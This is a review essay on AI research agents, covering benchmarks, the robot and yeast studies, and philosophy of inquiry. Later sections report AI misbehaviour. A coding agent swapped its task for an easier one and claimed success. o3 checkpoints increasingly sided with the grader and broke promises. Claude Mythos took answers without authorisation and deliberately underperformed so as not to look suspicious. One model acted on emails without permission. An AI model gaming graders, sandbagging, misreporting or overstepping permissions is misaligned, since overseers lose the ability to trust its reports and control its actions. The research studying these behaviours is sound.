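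In one forecasting project, SAGE repaired a program that had never started its experiment. The repaired program gave implausible results, which SAGE traced to a wrong denominator in the error measure. In a statistics project, SAGE found that supposedly different conditions gave identical outputs because the code wasn't varying the conditions.

Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a version of the same system that used a single free-form reflection. SAGE obtained a relevant measurement on 11 of 12 topics, and the simpler version did so on five. Infrastructure faults caused two of the simpler version's failures. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the simpler version on five.

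A judging model that didn't know which system had produced which work gave SAGE 52.0 out of 100, The AI Scientist's tree-search version 48.2 and the simpler version 24.8. SAGE's advantage came from writing and running code. It scored 34.6 for analysing results, below The AI Scientist's 39.2, but that gap is small enough to be noise.

Most of the simpler version's failures involved code that didn't run or didn't measure anything, so much of the gain may come from better handling of bugs. The comparison changed both the repair process and the method of diagnosis, and it counted recovered experiments, not correct diagnoses. Recovering experiments also didn't produce good papers. Another AI reviewer, applying the standards of a major conference, gave papers from both versions only two or three points out of ten, and some papers named data sets or methods that the code hadn't used.

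SAGE could stop without writing a paper, which the agents in the shadow evaluations could not do. It did so on one topic after running out of attempts without a measurement. The simpler version wrote a paper on that topic that contained unsupported claims.

### A stand-in for a researcher's judgement

If agents lack judgement, a person can supply it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, using research on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. A program could score how often the robot reached its goal, but it could not explain why the robot failed or choose which idea to test next. An earlier version of the research loop, modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch, had drifted into making small refinements to its current best design.

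The new loop requires an experiment card for every trial. Before training starts, the agent records on the card why it is running the experiment, what it expects and what result would prove it wrong. It can't change these entries afterwards. The researchers also built an oracle called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's views about what makes work interesting or convincing. At four points in each experiment, agents could ask it what to do next.

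The loop ran on 11 lines of research, once with the oracle and once without. Each version completed 27 experiments, and the results contradicted the agent's hypothesis in 20 of them with the oracle and 19 without it. The cards seem to have kept the agent's reporting honest in both versions. In one case without the oracle, a design improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agent recorded a failure because its card had required 3.

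The version without the oracle produced the best trained controller, after two failed attempts. The first attempt was intended to make the robot more consistent, but it also made the robot less responsive to obstacles. The second used a larger network with stronger incentives, which didn't help either. When the agents examined these results, they found that the expert program the robot was learning from turned but never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. They added sidestepping and braking to the demonstrations and trained the same kind of controller again. It scored 90.96 out of 100, about 12 points above the baseline for that line of work.

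The agents stopped adjusting the learner and reconsidered an assumption about its teacher. This kind of backtracking was missing from the shadow evaluations.

The oracle mainly changed what the agents tried. With it, they ran five experiments on adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, which agents without it never tried. One of these, a filter that altered the robot's speed near obstacles, gave the highest score of all, 92.43, although the researchers chose its setting using the same tests that produced the score. The oracle also passed lessons between lines of research. Without it, agents in seven lines separately discovered the problem with the expert before one of them acted on it.

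A different researcher operated each version, which may explain some of these differences. The cards and the scoring also reflected the researchers' views about good experiments, so human judgement helped even the version without the oracle. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the new loop without the cards. Their evidence that the cards prevent drift comes from a comparison with the older loop, which differed in other ways too.

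### Drift in the other direction

Earlier models often failed by claiming too much. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, planning and evaluation, and Claude models wrote the code and the papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards doesn't work. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors.

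When a task became difficult, the coding agent tended to replace it with an easier one. One project was supposed to combine a learned model of the world with a method that plans by searching a tree of possible actions. Training had completed only 1% of its steps when it hit a time limit. The agent treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the program with a simpler, more familiar method, dropping the idea the project was meant to test.

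The agents showed poor judgement in other ways. They went on to test a hypothesis when their baseline performed 95% below the published level, which made any comparison meaningless, and they reported success after obvious failures. People ended most of the failed experiments, so these runs provide little evidence about whether the agents would have recovered by themselves.

The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't overclaim in this way. They dropped attractive claims when the results were bad, perhaps too easily. Newer models and explicit instructions to verify results may explain the change. In both studies, the agents were weak at choosing experiments that could answer the question.

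### Nine hypotheses about yeast

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology shows what well-chosen measurements can add. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started with a database of about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast. A logic program searched it for patterns, and a statistical model linked the patterns to the levels of amino acids in cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. Language models designed experiments to test the top-ranked hypotheses and translated the designs into instructions for robots.

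The robots usually added an amino acid to stressed yeast and measured how well the yeast grew. They also checked whether the substance had built up inside the cells, and ran a control with a different substance to see whether the effect was specific.

| Substance and source of stress | Built up in cells? | Effect on resistance | Specific effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | yes | as predicted | yes |
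| Glutamate, spermine | unclear | as predicted | yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | unclear | opposite | no |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | yes | opposite | no |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | yes | opposite | yes |
| Arginine, lithium | yes | unclear | no |
| Proline, lactic acid | yes | unclear | no |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | no, it fell | as predicted | yes |
| Proline, formic acid | unclear | unclear | no |

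Three of the nine predictions about resistance were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and the results for the other three were unclear. Only the arginine and caffeine experiment matched its prediction on every measure. Even so, several of the interactions were new to science, including some that contradicted the predictions.

The extra measurements help distinguish the possible causes of failure. Proline built up in the cells but had no clear effect on resistance to lactic acid, which is some evidence against that hypothesis. In the experiment with formic acid, it wasn't clear that proline had built up, so the hypothesis may not have had a fair test. A system that measured only growth would have recorded the same unclear result in both cases.

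The system rarely used the results of one experiment to choose the next. It derived one hypothesis, about aminoadipate, from an earlier experiment's data, and tested another on data it already had. The others came from the original ranking. People prepared solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed the experiments for safety. They had also built the controls and measurements into the system, so it didn't have to work out what would make a fair test. Ross King, the study's senior author, told Wik that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

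### Judging a proposal before running it

A researcher also has to judge which experiments are worth running. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, published in August 2026, measures whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt confident about both and preferred one by at least two points on a five-point scale.

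Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results of the other models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, were indistinguishable from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at low effort. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals switched order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the prompt that had inspired it, despite instructions not to.

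The test measures agreement with researchers because there is no record of which projects would have succeeded. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* doubted that the raters had enough resources to form a considered view. Before the discussions, raters had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals, or six minutes each. At that stage, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time across all levels of confidence. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% partly by keeping only the clearest cases, so the models were failing on the comparisons that people found easiest.

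Choosing between proposals may be a different skill from the one missing in the shadow evaluations, where the experts liked the agents' initial hypotheses but the agents went wrong in testing them. A model could be bad at choosing between proposals but good at recognising a weak experiment, or the reverse.

### Three diagnoses

More persistence doesn't seem to be enough to fix the faults in the agents' papers, although the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations suggest that the agents had too little of it, like web-search models that answer before they have enough evidence. The scaffold in the Codex run made the agent continue until its money ran out, and the paper still had most of the same faults. The original agents also kept revising through many rejections. More persistence might still have helped the Personas agent, which never tried two of its three methods.

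Perhaps the agents persisted with the wrong approach. Neither made a fundamental change after the first day, although both could have started a subagent with no record of the failed attempts. This explanation fits the later part of both runs, but not the beginning of the TabPFN run, when the agent dropped six approaches in 14 hours. Telling that agent to stick with an approach for longer would have helped at first, when it switched too readily, but made things worse later, when it was too reluctant to switch.

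Poor judgement of what would settle the question can explain both. An agent that takes a small failed test as conclusive will abandon good approaches too early. If it also thinks several such failures prove a general negative, it has no reason to return to them. The same weakness would explain why Trehan and Chopra's agents kept testing a hypothesis against a broken baseline. The robot and yeast studies support this explanation, since their systems learned more from failures when people had specified in advance what each experiment should predict or measure.

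This diagnosis also has a difficulty. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations pointed out the worst faults, so the models could recognise many of them, but the criticism didn't change the experiments. In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in their own system, where a reviewer would object to an unsupported claim and the writing agent would only polish the wording. They propose counting a lesson as learned only if the records show that it changed a later action, and they found eight clear cases in their system's files. Web-search models had a similar problem when they rated a tool's results as useless but kept using it.

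Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to lock into one view. Another set of shadow evaluations, with three groups of agents, could help to decide. The first group would have to use its whole budget. The second would have to start again with a new approach after every two rejections. The third would receive a description of the data and results that would settle the question, written by the researchers who wrote the paper, but no hint about the answer. If the third group did much better than the others, the agents' main weakness would be in judging evidence. If it still responded to every failed test with another caveat, knowing what would settle the question wouldn't be enough, and the scaffold would have to turn each serious objection into a new experiment.

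## Whether the system itself is inquiring

The research agents that kept polishing papers built on weak experiments may have been trying to produce an acceptable paper more than to find anything out. An employee can likewise look into a complaint just to appear thorough, and the file may look much like one from a colleague who wants to know what happened. Philosophers disagree about how the two employees differ, and their accounts imply different answers about whether a research system inquires or only helps a person inquire.

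### Curiosity, intention and aim

Jane Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, imagines a detective and a rubbish collector who pick up the same items at a crime scene. Only the detective is inquiring, because only the detective is trying to work out who committed the crime. An inquirer's state of mind is directed at a question and sensitive to information that bears on it. Friedman's *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020) explains this state through attitudes towards questions, such as curiosity, wondering and deliberation. A person can have such an attitude without doing research. In Friedman's example, a walker wonders what the "S.S." in boats' names stands for, carries on walking, and looks it up only after winning a boat the next week.

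Another philosopher, Daniel Friedman, argues in *Intentions and Inquiry* that curiosity is neither sufficient nor necessary for inquiry. Someone who daydreams about the charges of subatomic particles, with no plan to learn anything, isn't inquiring in the way a physicist is. A disenchanted scientist may feel no curiosity about the question her employer assigned her, yet she designs and runs experiments to answer it. She is an inquirer because she has a question-directed intention, which is an intention to answer a question by forming a settled attitude towards an answer. Belief and certainty are settled attitudes, unlike a hunch, because a person who has them treats the answer as true and relies on it later.

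The two philosophers also discuss a detective, Morse, who investigates a murder he knows he committed. He takes the usual steps, but he isn't inquiring. Jane Friedman says this is because he isn't curious about a question he can already answer. Daniel Friedman says it is because Morse intends to look like an inquirer while covering up the crime. If Morse came close to decisive evidence, he would hide it, whereas an inquirer would collect it.

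Nicholas Smith's *A Conservative Approach to Group Inquiry* (2023) defines inquiry as activity that aims at finding the answer to a question. The definition doesn't mention curiosity or intention, but it does require an inquirer who has the question and seeks the answer. One objection is that an activity gets its aim from somebody's state of mind. If Morse's interviews count as concealment only because of what he intends, Smith's account may depend on attitudes after all.

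| Account | Disenchanted scientist | Guilty detective | Deep research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Friedman: a question-directed attitude | Not inquiring, if she has no such attitude | Not inquiring | Inquiring only if it has something like curiosity or deliberation |
| Daniel Friedman: a question-directed intention | Inquiring | Not inquiring | Inquiring if something in it works as an intention |
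| Smith: activity aimed at an answer | Inquiring | Not inquiring, if his aim is concealment | Its activity is inquiry, but the inquirer may be the user |

Jane Friedman could reply that the scientist does have the right kind of attitude, because she deliberates over her experiments. A research system that weighs sources in its written reasoning might then qualify too, if the text reflects real deliberation.

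Some philosophers set a lower bar for having attitudes. In *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, Luis Rosa describes a dog looking for a buried bone as inquiring into where the bone is, although the dog has no words for the question. Rosa intends his account to be compatible with Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states if attributing them to it successfully predicts and explains its behaviour. By that standard, "it is trying to find out who owns the firm" may be a good description of a deep research system. Soares's behaviourist sense of "wanting" would allow a similar description. Christiano's objection that the goal comes from the prompt is weaker here, since the disenchanted scientist's question also came from someone else.

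### What an intention does

Daniel Friedman relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, which focuses on what an intention does once formed. An intention prompts a search for means, rules out conflicting options and resists needless reconsideration. Someone who merely wants to go to the supermarket may never act on it, but someone who intends to go has to find a route, can't also plan to spend the same hour at the dentist, and won't keep reopening the decision without a reason.

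In a research system, several parts contribute to each of these roles:

| Role of an intention | User's request | Scaffold | Stored notes | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a search for means | States what to find out | Calls the model again after each result | List what is still missing | Writes the next query or experiment |
| Ruling out conflicting options | Sets conditions, such as "trials since 2020" | Blocks some actions and checks answers against the conditions | Carry the conditions forward | Follows the conditions that appear in its prompt |
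| Resisting needless reconsideration | Stays the same throughout the run | Repeats the question and can reopen a run that ended too early | Record which approaches failed | Has a learned tendency to continue or give up |

Finding ways to reach a goal depends mostly on the model, while the other roles depend more on the surrounding text and software. For example, when the model managing the email inbox acted without permission, the instruction to wait had usually already dropped out of its notes.

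One objection to this way of looking for intentions is that it would find them in very simple programs. The program that finds the lowest toxic dose also chooses its next test, rules out half the doses and never changes its target, but few people would call it an inquirer. But it can't look for new means of reaching that target. If the testing kit broke, the program couldn't come up with another test, while a research agent might repair the kit or find published data.

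According to Daniel Friedman, people with intentions are open to rational criticism, so we can fault an inquirer for failing to gather more evidence. Simple programs lack this feature of intentions too. When a counter in the scaffold ends a search too soon, we blame the developer who set it. Language models are a less clear case. If we point out that a model has ignored a fatal flaw, it may fix the flaw, but that doesn't settle whether it was at fault or only needed a better prompt.

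An intention also ends once the person believes they have achieved it. Daniel Friedman gives the example of a president who has just been sworn in and can't sensibly still intend to become president. When people check answers they already know, as a surgeon does when rereading a chart before removing a kidney, Friedman explains this as a new intention to be certain. A research system does something similar when its scaffold triggers a separate check of a proposed answer.

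An intention directed at a question is different from a standing goal. A system could meet all of Daniel Friedman's requirements for an inquirer and have no aim left after answering.

### Whether the whole can inquire when no part does

Groups of people are a possible model for a system that divides these roles among its parts. Smith draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that people form a group with beliefs of its own by openly committing to act together. The group can then believe something that no member believes. For example, a committee might adopt a compromise forecast that every member privately thinks is slightly wrong.

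Another philosopher, Habgood-Coote, objects that this approach suits two people taking a walk better than a large investigation, where a few leaders decide and the members do different jobs. Smith replies that members can jointly authorise some people to make commitments for all of them. In a laboratory, signing an employment contract and continuing to turn up might be enough to join the shared commitment.

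If Smith is right, a group can inquire and believe in ways that its parts don't. But the parts of Smith's groups are people, who can commit themselves, and it isn't clear that Co-Scientist's Ranking agent, a copy of Gemini, has agreed to anything. So the comparison with laboratories doesn't show that Co-Scientist is an inquirer. The comparison fits the leukaemia project better if the group consists of the scientists and oncologists, with Co-Scientist as their equipment.

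Daniel Friedman's account may make it easier to attribute an intention to the machine. Friedman says that we should understand intentions by their function and that a person needn't be able to reflect on an intention's exact content. If the request, scaffold, notes and model together do everything an intention does, one could say that the whole system has the intention even though no part does. Friedman doesn't take this step, and someone could reject it by insisting that an intention must belong to a single mind.

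Smith points out that on every current view, a successful inquiry ends in at least a belief, or something as demanding. This raises a further difficulty, because if the user is the inquirer, the inquiry doesn't succeed until the user reads the report and believes the answer, and a nightly report that nobody opens would leave it unfinished.

If the system is the inquirer, it needs something like a belief of its own, meaning a settled attitude that guides its later actions and not only a written answer. Some small models fell far short of this, since they estimated that answering immediately was their best option and then kept searching. The agents that worked on alignment failures came closer, because each new session relied on what earlier ones had found.

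### Tests for where the aim lies

Imagine that researchers run a system on the bus company's question about electric buses and change one thing halfway through.

| Change | Result if the changed part was holding the aim | Result if something else was holding it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the question in the prompt with one about trams, but keep the notes | The system starts work on trams | It continues with buses or points out the mismatch |
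| Delete the notes, but keep the question | It loses track of what it was asked | It begins again on buses and loses only time |
| Show the question once and stop repeating it | It wanders off after the next obstacle | It returns to buses |
| Delete the question, but keep the notes | It stops or asks what to do | It works out the question from the notes and continues |

Some existing results are relevant to these tests. DeepSeek's model searched well after its scaffold deleted the history, which suggests that the question in the prompt was enough to guide its search. In the email experiment, the notes could include the task but omit the instruction to wait, so different parts of an aim may be stored in different places.

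A system that switches to trams may only be obeying its latest instructions, as a human assistant would if the company changed the assignment. But an assistant would probably notice the change and ask whether the bus research was still needed, so researchers should record whether the system mentions the change as well as what it does next.

There is also a limit to what researchers could find inside the model with these tests. A model's trained parameters usually stay fixed during a run, and each call depends on those parameters and the text in the prompt. If researchers gave the same text to a fresh copy, it would continue in the same way, apart from random variation. The question about buses must therefore be somewhere in the text. Training makes the model generally ready to take up whatever question the text contains.

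Training could instead build a standing goal into the parameters, where it would survive any change to the prompt or notes. The four changes also wouldn't reveal a goal like Morse's, since he could stay on the case without reminders and still be covering it up. To detect such a goal, researchers have to create a conflict between answering the question and whatever other goal the system might have.

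### Models that side with their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader.

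The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its training documents, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

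Both sets of documents had to describe a conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified that party every time.

They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

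Another test concerned honesty instead of style. The model had promised a supervisor something and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues measure differences in coding style with log-odds, which prevents rates close to 0% or 100% from hiding an effect. If p is the rate under one belief and q the rate under the other, the gap is

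log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)).

This gives about 4.2 for broken promises in the late version and 0.7 in the early one. Believing that the grader rewarded completion therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about two in the early one.

Højmark and colleagues also recount a similar incident from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like Morse, it already had the answer and was trying to make its work look like an honest attempt.

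Most approval-seeking is less extreme, because the model doesn't already know the answer. It may investigate properly when that is the best way to please the grader. The disenchanted scientist also works for a reward, her salary, and Daniel Friedman still counts her as an inquirer. The test is whether the scientist or the model would still try to answer the question if an easier route to the reward appeared. If she still ran the experiments after finding that her employer never checked the data, she would be inquiring. A model that stopped experimenting once it learned that the grader looked only at the prose would be closer to Morse.

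A reward-seeking tendency looks more like a standing goal than anything else researchers have found in these systems, since it affects both coding style and promise-keeping and doesn't depend on any particular question. But Højmark and colleagues measured how models respond to beliefs about a grader, and their definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

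The effect may not appear in every model, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. Both results can be right, because the models and their training differ.

### How a trait spreads in training

Training can make a trait more common even when nobody rewards the trait itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form,

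change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

For a language model, z records whether an attempt has the trait, w is the weight training gives the attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when attempts with the trait tend to receive more weight than the others.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 40% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training weights attempts by their success rate, the mean success rate w̄ is 0.54 and the covariance between the trait and success is 0.024. The share of attempts that reason about the grader rises by 0.024 / 0.54, or about 4.4 percentage points, in one round. After ten such rounds it would be about 80%. Real training doesn't weight attempts exactly this way, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the changes in models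 trained with group-relative policy optimization, the method used for many search agents.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success. For example, if successful attempts happen to use long sentences, training can make long sentences more common. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader rewards could help with both a software task and a history question, while a trick for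 passing one set of software tests would be useless on the history question. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning takes over when the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

This supports Christiano's expectation that success in many settings could teach a system to want reward. It also applies directly to research systems, because developers train them on large, varied sets of questions to make them useful. That training may give the systems a lasting goal that answering the questions doesn't require. However, the predictions cover only the direction of training's effect, and the Olmo result suggests that the effect may be too weak to matter in a particular model.

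### Having something at stake

Some philosophers think that good judgement does require lasting concerns. John Haugeland argued that computers lack real understanding because nothing matters to them. Enactivist writers, who trace the mind to the way living things keep themselves alive, make a related claim. Sugar matters to a bacterium, on their view, because the bacterium has to feed itself or die. Applied to research, the argument would be:

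1. A hard question involves far more facts than anyone can examine, and no set of rules can say in advance which ones matter.
2. Things matter only to a being for which events can go well or badly.
3. Events can't go well or badly for a research system.
4. A research system therefore can't tell what matters, except by relying on people who can.

If this argument works, it supports standing goals, which the debate over tools and agents didn't do, because staying alive remains an aim after any particular question is settled. The disenchanted scientist isn't a counterexample, because she has a career and a life at stake even if she doesn't care about the experiment. Rosa also connects inquiry with motivation, holding that an inquirer always wants or needs to know the answer.

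The agents that committed early to weak approaches fit the argument well. They fixed minor flaws and left fatal ones, as if the difference did not matter. In the robot study, the agents with stored advice from a human researcher may have been relying on the researcher's judgment of what was worthwhile.

Other results fit it poorly, because the systems picked out the relevant details from many irrelevant ones. In the black-hole problem, GPT-6 Astra recognised which formulas held only in five dimensions, and the robot agents without the researcher's advice traced their failures to the expert program.

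A defender of the argument could say that these systems learned from text by people who cared about such things. That may well be true, but a defender who says so concedes that a sense of relevance learned from others can be enough to answer hard questions. The dispute is then about the limits of what a system can answer this way.

The rival explanation is that judgement comes from training and feedback. A model can attempt millions of coding and mathematics problems and learn quickly which attempts worked. It gets far less feedback on whether an experiment was worth a month of a laboratory's time. This would explain why agents calculate and program well but choose experiments badly. Having something at stake also doesn't guarantee good judgement. The researchers who rated AI safety proposals had careers in the field, yet their first ratings agreed only slightly more often than they would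 have by chance.

Since both explanations predict much of the current pattern, a better test would be to train a model on the outcomes of thousands of completed experiments in several fields, then have it choose experiments in a field left out of its training. If its choices there improved greatly, feedback would be enough and the model wouldn't need a life to protect. If they didn't improve no matter how much data it received, the argument from stakes would look stronger, although the model might need a different kind of feedback.

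Reward-seeking also shows that the kind of stake matters. A model that seeks its grader's approval has something to gain in every task, at least behaviourally. That gives it a reason to focus on what the grader will notice, which may have little to do with what would settle the question.

### Choosing the question

Even a system with excellent judgement about evidence might not know what to ask. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "executional intelligence", the ability to carry out a given task, from "investigatory intelligence", the ability to decide what is worth investigating. It tests investigatory intelligence with Deep Data Research, which gives a model a database but no question.

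The opening prompt only names a subject, as in "Start analysing the user with userid=2048". The model can then query the database and run Python code with no set limit. Its scaffold has no planning or memory module. The model writes down its findings after each step, and when it decides to stop, it writes a final report.

The subjects are 100 hospital patients, 91 people with wearable sensors and 100 American companies. For each one, the researchers held back written material, such as doctors' notes, survey answers or parts of an annual report, and turned it into a checklist of facts that someone could work out from the remaining data. A model's score is the share of the 2,058 facts that its findings support.

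Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, at 47.7%, and GPT-5.2 was the next-best proprietary model, at 37.1%. Newer models may do much better. On company data, Claude's working notes supported 77.6% of the facts on average, but its final reports supported only 60.6%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 44.8% and 21.2%. Both models left out many facts they had found, perhaps because they judged them unimportant or kept the reports short. GPT-5.2's reports on patients, however, scored slightly higher than its notes.

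The test only partly separates choosing questions from answering them. People still choose the subject and tell the model to analyse it. The checklist contains what doctors, companies and survey designers considered worth recording, so a model gets no credit on it for an important question they missed. A model could also score well by examining everything, without much sense of what matters.

Even so, Deep Data Research gives more reason than an ordinary assignment does to think that the system is the one inquiring. Suppose the model notices that a patient's kidney function fell and checks whether this followed a change of medicine. The user never asked about kidneys and may not have thought of the question, so it is hard to say the user was inquiring into it. On Daniel Friedman's account, the model might have a question-directed intention about the kidneys as a means of carrying out its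 general instruction.

The model doesn't need a standing goal for this, because it can drop the question when it moves to the next patient. Scientists often keep a question in mind, sometimes for years, and return to it when a new method or an odd result makes progress possible, rather like Jane Friedman's walker with the boats. To test whether a system does this, researchers could give it one database that raises a question and, several unrelated assignments later, another that could answer it. A system that made the connection unprompted would have an aim that outlasted its assignment. But that aim might be only a line in a file of open questions that the scaffold adds to the prompt at the start of each job and that anyone can delete.
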